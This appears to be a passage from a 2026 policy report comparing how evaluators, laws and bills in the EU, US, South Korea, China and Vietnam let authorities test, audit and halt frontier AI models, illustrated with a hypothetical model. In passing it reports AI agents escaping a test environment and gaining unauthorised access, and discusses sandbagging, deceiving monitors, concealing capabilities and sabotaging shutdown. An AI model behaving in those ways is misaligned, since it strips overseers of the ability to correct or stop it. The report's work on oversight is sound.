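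The first step is to embed evaluators, from organisations such as METR, inside each company and give them access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators might notice that a team had dropped a test to meet a deadline, or had trained a model on questions very like those in its evaluation. An assessor who arrives after training could miss this, because they see only the finished model and the company's records. But evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions, which would make them a less independent layer of control.

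Amodei's next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step is for their governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones. Perez describes the proposal as embedded evaluators plus "coordinated capability checkpoints". A checkpoint would presumably be a level of ability at which companies wait for evaluators to confirm that their safeguards are good enough. Microsoft's government test determines whether a finished model may go on sale, while a checkpoint could also delay the training of the next one. Rival companies would have to accept the same checkpoints, and Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.

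*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of what its chief executive thinks the law should require, which fits the employees' point that it is hard to slow down alone.

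Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay on the day it appeared, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman committed the company to embedded evaluators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already written in July, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a proposal, that everyone at the frontier now accepted third-party testing.

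In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve that lead, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This commercial interest is a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose the evaluators and set the checkpoints. It doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Amodei does want governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

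### The developers' own frameworks

Both designs go well beyond developers' own safety frameworks, which work mainly through if-then commitments. The developer lists the dangerous abilities it will watch for and the level at which each one calls for added safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) tracks abilities that, without adequate mitigation, could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale.

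Laboratories can also promise to pause development. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but the experts may still disagree about which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous".

Under a voluntary framework, the developer itself sets the level, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results, so one mistaken belief inside the company can affect every stage. The developer can also change the rules. Microsoft, for example, expects to revise its framework significantly. The frameworks also do little once a model is in use. Perez examined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model already running.

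Developers have proposed stricter rules for legislators to adopt. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would require developers to test for four kinds of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that developers would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from seeking out a lenient one.

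The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticises OpenAI's proposal for describing the legal structure in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the structure depends on. Microsoft recognises that much of this is still missing, and asks governments to invest in the science, staff and secure facilities for testing.

### What a rule for stopping must specify

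According to Perez, a rule for stopping any technology has to settle what can be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence triggers the stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. An escalator is a simple case. The button stops the steps, anyone may press it, the trigger is a visible danger, and nobody needs special expertise to recognise it.

Any rider can press an escalator's stop button, but this safeguard can still fail because no rider has the job of using it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and that the man died ten days later.

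For AI, the answers differ from one scheme to another.

| | Microsoft's framework | Amodei's proposal | Developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted | Releases, access to computing, unauthorised actions by agents | Development of more capable models | Mainly development and release |
| Who may stop it | Government; for agents, whoever controls the brake | Companies acting together, with government support | The developer |
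| What evidence triggers it | Test results; signs of unauthorised activity | Reaching a checkpoint without adequate safeguards | The developer's test results |
| Whose knowledge counts | Developer, outside assessor and government | Developer and embedded evaluators | Mainly the developer |

Microsoft wants someone outside the AI system to control the safety brake, but its summary of the framework does not specify who. The wholesaler's manager would know what the payment agent is supposed to do, but could stop only that agent. Calloway could stop every copy of Alder, but would lose revenue and anger customers by doing so. A government has less of a commercial interest but will usually learn of the problem last. It would make sense for more than one of them to have a brake, and for at least one to have a duty to use it.

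The trigger is also hard to define. A $6,000 payment clearly breaks the agent's $5,000 limit, but forty permitted payments could be fraud or just normal activity on a busy afternoon. Someone who understands the business has to judge which, and a rule that ignores the manager's knowledge will get some cases wrong. People can disagree much more about a frontier model. When the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the dispute was largely about who should make the final decision about their safety.

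Stopping a system can also do harm. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown is meant to prevent, so operators follow a set order. If the wholesaler cuts off its agent halfway through a batch of payments, it may not know which suppliers it has paid. The rule therefore needs to define a safe state for the system to stop in and require records that show where it stopped.

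A complete design also needs conditions for restarting a stopped system, including who decides and on what evidence. Perez finds that existing rules almost entirely neglect restart conditions. Passing the test that led to the stop isn't enough, because a developer can adjust a model until it passes that test without fixing the wider problem. A new test designed by different people would be better evidence. The system could then return in stages, first to a few customers under close monitoring and later to everyone.

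The rule must also specify what happens if nobody decides. If the stop lapses after a fixed time, the government has to keep showing that the system is dangerous. If the stop continues until someone lifts it, the developer has to show that the system is safe. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies when operation may resume.

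## What the laws in force let authorities test, inspect and stop

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, test it, and tell its developer to take it off the market. Authorities in South Korea, China and Vietnam can also order some AI systems or services to stop, on quite different grounds. No AI law in the United States lets an authority halt a dangerous model.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

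The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission began enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models have the strictest duties and must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, this covers the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot assess a developer without reliable information about what its models can do.

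If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, testers may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

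Hiding the tests makes it harder for a developer to train its next model to pass them, and access to the weights lets testers use much stronger methods to elicit a model's capabilities, but neither helps much against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests).

The Commission can then require a developer to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. On paper, the condition for mitigation is stricter than the condition for a recall. The Commission can require mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could in principle order one without having tested the model. It would probably still want good evidence. Developers can challenge every Commission decision in the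 Court of Justice, according to Mishcon's *Recital 169* page, part of a law firm's guide to the Act, and the judges might well ask why a milder measure wouldn't have worked.

Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" these measures, but Perez points out that its requests are binding, because refusal can lead to a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds access or gives misleading answers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond.

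Suppose Calloway sells Alder in Europe. The AI Office asks for the records of Alder's cyberattack tests, finds them inadequate, and runs its own evaluation with access to the weights. Alder completes attacks that it failed in Calloway's tests. The Commission could then require stronger filters or tell Calloway to withdraw Alder. If Calloway had a turnover of $5 billion and refused, it would risk a fine of up to $150 million. If it would lose more than that by leaving the European market, it might prefer to pay, though the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing.

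The July regulation also provides a faster route for emergencies. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This resembles the provisional order in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commission also needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, and the regulation sets no date on which the measures lapse.

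A developer might also challenge the emergency power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under parts of Articles 92 and 101 that call for detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and neither article mentions interim measures. Until a court rules, the emergency power is less certain than the power to withdraw a model under Article 93.

These measures mainly concern a model's availability on the European market. An order to withdraw Alder there would leave it running for customers in other countries. It also isn't clear that the order would cover a model that Calloway was still testing on its own computers. OpenAI was testing its agents on its own computers when they broke out in July.

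### How the Commission has used these powers

The enforcement steps reported so far are all requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests were made on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect, and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, citing an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner.

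In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

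Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this step an investigation. That may overstate what has happened, since the Commission can request information without opening formal proceedings. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

If the Commission moves on to testing, it may not have enough people. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They would have to cover every general-purpose model on the European market, so the right to appoint outside experts is important. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. That could rule out some of the most experienced people, since developers are among the main customers for this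 kind of testing.

### The stop requirement for high-risk systems

The AI Act also has a "stop" button rule for high-risk systems, but it has little to do with the Commission's powers over frontier models. The high-risk category is based mainly on how people use a system, such as for deciding who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it "to a halt in a safe state".

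Perez notes that the decision to press this stop button belongs to the overseer at the company using the system. No public authority has the right to press it. The company must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the supplier's instructions, but it often has no independent way to find out what is wrong. The Act doesn't define a safe state.

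These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that slow preparation of technical standards and national enforcement bodies made compliance harder than expected. According to Xinhua, the rules will now apply from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models kept their original start date.

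The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits developers who sign it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But Perez observes that each developer judges for itself whether the risks are unacceptable.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, relies on disclosure. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, companies and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects whistleblowers. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that don't comply.

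Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording, and reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The Act's current version, from March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

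Perez finds that neither law specifies what the authority should do with a report, or ensures that it has the expertise and legal power to intervene. Suppose Alder deceives Calloway's monitoring system and Calloway reports this to California within the day. State officials would know about the danger sooner than without the law. They could ask Calloway to stop Alder, but SB 53 would not let them order it to. The law provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers.

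SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit either, but two newer California laws lay some of the groundwork for one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) described both laws as recently signed and said Newsom had ordered agencies to speed up their implementation.

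*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes a new state commission that would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would help an auditor check whether a model complies with state law. An advanced standard would describe what it takes to go substantially beyond compliance, including whether the model's risk is appropriate given its uses and the people it affects. The state could designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor had shown it could assess models against the advanced standard.

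In that version, the commission would have seven members, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI. The state would have until July 1, 2027 to set it up. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a developer liable, and the bill would not require developers to hire an IVO.

Developers can choose whether to hire a California IVO, which makes it a much weaker check than the FRONTIER Act's version, where the largest developers would have to retain one. A developer confident of a good result might hire a California IVO to reassure customers or insurers, while one with something to hide could decline. Voluntary audits could still help a state prepare to make audits compulsory later, because it will need qualified auditors and standards for them to apply, and both take time to develop. The governor's November recommendations would make independent oversight mandatory and add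 a power to order shutdowns.

Of the California laws in Perez's survey, only the AI Transparency Act contains a binding stop requirement. Companies that license out an AI image or video generator must make sure it can mark its output as AI-generated. If a licensee removes that ability, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee must stop using the system. Other licensees can keep using it. American developers have no similar legal duty to cut off a customer who uses a model to help with a cyberattack.

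### The federal executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models but leaves testing voluntary. Perez explains that it directs officials to work with developers on a framework under which the government could examine certain models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning government approval before a developer may proceed. The administration announced a voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check what developers have agreed to.

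Thirty days could be enough to find an obvious danger but is short for thorough testing, and a developer that disliked the first results could end the arrangement. The order gives officials no power to delay a release or halt a model already in use. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this addresses misuse only after it happens.

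The order also divides its security tasks among five officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, without putting any of them in charge. A week later, the government used export-control rules to suspend access to two Anthropic models, and none of the five officials was involved.

### South Korea, China and Vietnam

South Korea has had something close to an emergency order since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez reproduces, lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

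This trigger is simple and does not depend on the developer's own view of the risk. But the law does not require anyone to build a way to shut a system down. The science minister can only recommend that companies do so, and a company that ignored the recommendation might be unable to obey an order quickly. Because any agency head can act, each might also wait for another to do so.

South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fill this gap. Operators must manage risks and respond to safety accidents, and the minister can order them to "cease or correct" a violation after an investigation. That power could work against a company that had neglected its safety duties for months, but it would be too slow to stop an attack already under way and wouldn't cover a dangerous model whose operator had followed the rules. The Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown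 only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

China's rules give regulators more direct control, mainly over content. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The measures also provide for security assessments, but Perez finds that the technical document used in those assessments doesn't require a provider to be able to halt its model.

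Newer Chinese measures, in effect since July 2026, cover services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. This is closer to a safety rule for dangerous systems, but it applies to a consumer service and not to the model behind it. The measures would not stop another company from offering the same model as a coding agent.

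Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law in allocating responsibility. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act during a transition period if they find a risk of serious harm, even before an incident.

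The table below compares the main laws. "None" in the review column means that the stopping provision itself contains no special procedure for challenging an order.

| Law | Testing | Audit | Stopping | Trigger | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can test, with access to weights | Commission can appoint outside experts | Restriction, withdrawal, recall; urgent interim measures | "Necessary and appropriate"; for interim measures, urgency and an apparent violation | Court of Justice |
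| California SB 53 | By the developer | Not required | No power | An incident triggers only a report | No order to review |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | By the developer | Not required | No power | An incident triggers only a report | No order to review |
| California SB 813 | Standards for assessing models | Designation of IVOs | No power | No trigger | No order to review |
| California AB 1405 | No power | Registry of auditors | No power | No trigger | No order to review |
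| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Not required | No power | No trigger | No order to review |
| China, Interim Measures | Security assessment | Not required | Suspension of the service | Refusal to correct a violation, or a serious case | None |
| South Korea, Informatization Act | No power | Not required | Emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | None, but "good cause" excuses refusal |
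| South Korea, AI Act | By the operator | Ministry can investigate | Order to cease a violation | Violation found by an investigation | None |
| Vietnam, AI law | Authorities can require reassessment | Conformity assessment | Suspension or recall | Serious incident; for older systems, risk of serious harm | None |

### What forty instruments leave out

Perez surveyed forty instruments to find out how common binding rules on stopping AI are. The survey covers laws and international agreements whose main purpose is to govern AI, as well as technical standards and company frameworks. It leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban certain outputs, such as deepfakes. An instrument counted as binding if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required a system to have the means to stop.

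Seven of the forty met this test: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, the two Chinese measures, the two South Korean acts and Vietnam's law. Only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older South Korean act provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other four provide a way to stop a service or a particular use of a system.

Seven in forty understates how common binding stop requirements are among national laws. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which cannot be binding. Counting the chatbot laws as one entry, as Perez's table does, gives sixteen national and regional entries, seven of which have a binding stop requirement.

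A more serious problem is that those seven laws specify so little. When the wholesaler uses Alder to pay invoices, Alder runs on Calloway's servers, the program that directs it runs on a cloud company's servers, and a bank makes the payments. If an authority orders Calloway to stop Alder, the agent can't plan new payments, but the bank may still make those already ordered. If the wholesaler shuts down its own program, Alder keeps working for everyone else. A complete stop might require all of these companies to act in the right order.

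None of the surveyed instruments provides for halting a system at several places at once, and none in force covers the servers, chips or power supply. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to coordination because they set out who must notify whom when something goes wrong, but they don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

The laws also do little to preserve evidence. A hurried shutdown can destroy the logs investigators need to work out what an agent did, but Perez found only one partial rule on this, the Chinese duty to keep records when a human-like service stops. Losing those logs would also make it harder to decide whether a system is safe to restart, and none of the forty instruments assigns that decision to anyone.

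## Bills and proposals for emergency shutdown orders

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024. Since then, members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have all proposed legal ways to halt a dangerous model. The proposals differ on who decides, how imminent the danger must be, and whether a judge must approve first.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version of the model under the developer's control. The developer had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do this, and had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing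 clusters had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model. None of the laws now in force that Perez surveyed puts such a requirement on the companies that run the servers.

The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to sue. Early versions allowed suits before any harm had occurred, which Anthropic and other critics opposed. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that limited these suits to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

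Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that a "kill switch" would hurt open-source work because programmers would hesitate to build on software that its maker might delete. This objection is weak against the final text, which covered only copies that the developer controlled. But that limit also meant the duty did not apply to weights that other people had already downloaded.

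Governor Newsom's veto message of September 29, 2024 objected mainly to which models the bill covered. The bill selected models by size and cost, and Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Focusing on the largest models, he wrote, "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, so a large model doing trivial work would face strict rules. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

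Newsom's point about size looks stronger now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. But it isn't an argument against being able to stop a model, and Newsom's own recommendations in November 2026 included a power to order shutdowns.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. In September, LegiScan still listed no action after the bill's July referral to committee. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its six sponsors, was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill, and hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

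As introduced, the bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is in the lowest tier, even with no revenue. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

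The middle tier adds the published framework, the yearly compliance audit, registration with the government, and a summary, normally quarterly, of the catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models. Only the top tier needs an IVO.

Emergency orders can apply to all three tiers, but the Secretary of Commerce would know much less about the smaller developers. Suppose a start-up with no customers spends $900 million on a model that turns out to be very good at cyberattacks. The Secretary could suspend the model, but no outside assessor would be required to give a warning, and the bill gives no one the power to subpoena the start-up's records. The warning would probably have to come from the start-up or one of its employees.

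In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially, and employees could use that channel for some dangers, but the bill would not protect them from being dismissed for doing so.

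The bill counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, but it doesn't define "loss of control". An escape from a test environment, like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, would probably qualify. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a sponsor describes that escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### What "imminent catastrophic risk" means

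The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if any of these presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Internal use matters because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

The definition of the trigger is ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, and an imminent one is a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. If Calloway's model, Alder, could help a terrorist group build a weapon over the next three years, that risk would already be present and the Secretary could act immediately.

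On a narrower reading, the harm itself must be close. The word "imminent" and the section's title, which refers to emergency orders, both support this reading. The Secretary might then have to wait for signs that a group was using Alder. A court would probably have to settle which reading is right, and until then a cautious Secretary could apply the section very differently from an aggressive one.

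The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion in property damage. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government too, so the Secretary could not use this power against a lawful military use of a model, however dangerous.

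### How an IVO gets a licence and when it must refer a model

To get a licence, an independent verification organisation (IVO) must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the methods it plans to use. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete, or if a model that the IVO verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the second case, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to make it. This gives IVOs a reason to put their doubts in writing. Because each developer chooses its own IVO, the government controls IVOs mainly through the licence.

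Victims of a disaster would have much less recourse, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The exception is when a victim proves wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But under this rule, an IVO that was careless would risk little more than losing its licence.

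The 72-hour referral duty applies only if a model's safeguards also fail the bill's cost-benefit test. An IVO that considered Alder very dangerous but thought its benefits outweighed the danger would therefore have no duty to refer it. The Secretary's own power has no exception for such models.

Referrals would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and must then license an IVO, and the largest developers have up to a year after that to hire one. If the bill became law in January 2027, the first referral might not come until late 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, so for almost two years the Secretary might be able to halt models without a licensed IVO to help identify the dangerous ones.

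Staffing could lengthen the delay. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's office, which must write all these rules, exists only because of a single line in the definitions. The bill funds the office only through fees that cover the cost of registration.

### One order from finding to expiry

Suppose the bill has become law and Calloway's IVO finds in 2029 that Alder poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If Calloway challenges the order and everyone uses nearly all the time allowed, the dates could look like this.

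| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO reaches its finding |
| March 4 | The IVO refers Alder to the Secretary, at the end of its 72 hours |
| March 6 | The Secretary serves a provisional order on Calloway |
| March 9 | Last day for the Secretary to notify Congress |
| March 16 | Calloway requests a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| April 15 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
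| April 19 | The Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional order would lapse |
| July 18 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Without a renewal, Alder stays suspended for 134 days.

The Secretary has less time if the hearing goes quickly, because a provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that date falls within the 45 days. If Calloway requested a hearing on March 8 and the Secretary decided on March 20, the provisional order would lapse on March 27.

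Missing that date through an administrative mistake could put Alder back into use even though nobody had fixed the problem. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

If Calloway ignores the order, it faces a fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The most it could owe for ten days of a single continuing violation is

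10 × $10 million = $100 million.

Running Alder for customers and using it internally might count as two violations a day, which would double the maximum.

With an annual turnover of $5 billion, Calloway takes in about $137 million in ten days. The basic fine is smaller than that, so a company might be tempted to pay it and carry on, but the other penalties make this much less attractive. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the order, and anyone who wilfully violates it, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

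### When the developer can go to court

Calloway first has to challenge the provisional order within the department that issued it. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, but must show Calloway all the information behind the order. The bill does not define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary needs to win.

In the example, Calloway cannot ask a court to review the Secretary's evidence until April 19. It must then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can overturn the final order if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard mostly ask whether an official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, so they would not decide for themselves how dangerous Alder is.

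The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, although a developer can still argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. An official could suspend a model for 45 days on weak evidence, let the suspension lapse without a final order, and apparently never have to defend it to a judge. If the suspension stopped all of Calloway's business, it would cost the company about $616 million in revenue.

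The bill's emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official acted on that ground under another law, the action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

This would keep officials from avoiding the hearing and the time limits if they admitted that catastrophic risk was their reason. They could still use export-control rules, as the government did against Anthropic in June 2026, and cite some other danger. The developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

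### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from 2026, would require developers to have the technical means to stop a model, which the FRONTIER Act largely leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. It would apparently not cover a rich laboratory with no product, although the FRONTIER Act would.

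The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to intervene, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu argues that because AI systems can "resist human intervention", the government needs both clear authority to intervene and a way to shut them down.

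Attempted concealment by a model is one of several listed triggers. Tom's Hardware also lists the incidents that companies would have to report:

- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- concealment of a capability from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario.

These are more specific than "imminent catastrophic risk", and some can occur before anyone gets hurt. If Calloway's engineers told Alder to stop and it disabled the command, they would have clear evidence of a problem without estimating how many people it might kill. Concealment is harder to establish because Calloway would first have to find out what Alder can really do, which is difficult if the model underperforms on purpose.

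This bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. That is slow for an emergency power, because an agent that sabotaged its own shutdown could do a lot of damage before Homeland Security heard about it.

The fines are higher, however. Tom's Hardware reports that defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, so Calloway's ten days could cost $200 million. The bill also has a lower tier of fines of up to $2 million a day.

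Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorise a halt because of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to that Act's emergency section. Without that reference, an order from Homeland Security could be unenforceable when the danger was greatest. The simplest solution would be to put the Kill Switch Act's technical duties into the FRONTIER Act and leave one department in charge of orders.

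### Proposals that put the check before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would work more like a condition for release than a shutdown order. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not release a model without complying with its requirements. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

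This trigger is easy to apply because officials only have to establish whether a developer has cooperated. It would also give them test results before customers depended on the model. However, the trigger doesn't depend on how well the model does in the tests. If Alder did badly, the department would have strong evidence that it was dangerous, but the government would still need a separate power to keep it off the market.

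OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would restrict releases even less. The evaluator could not block a model, and a deadline would let the developer release it even if testing was unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology extends its objection about missing test methods to the blueprint's "procurement gate", a condition on government purchases. The deadline and the missing methods together are a serious weakness, because testing is most likely to be unfinished when testers are still working out how to do it. A deadline does protect developers from indefinite delay, but a deadline for a named official to make a decision would also do that.

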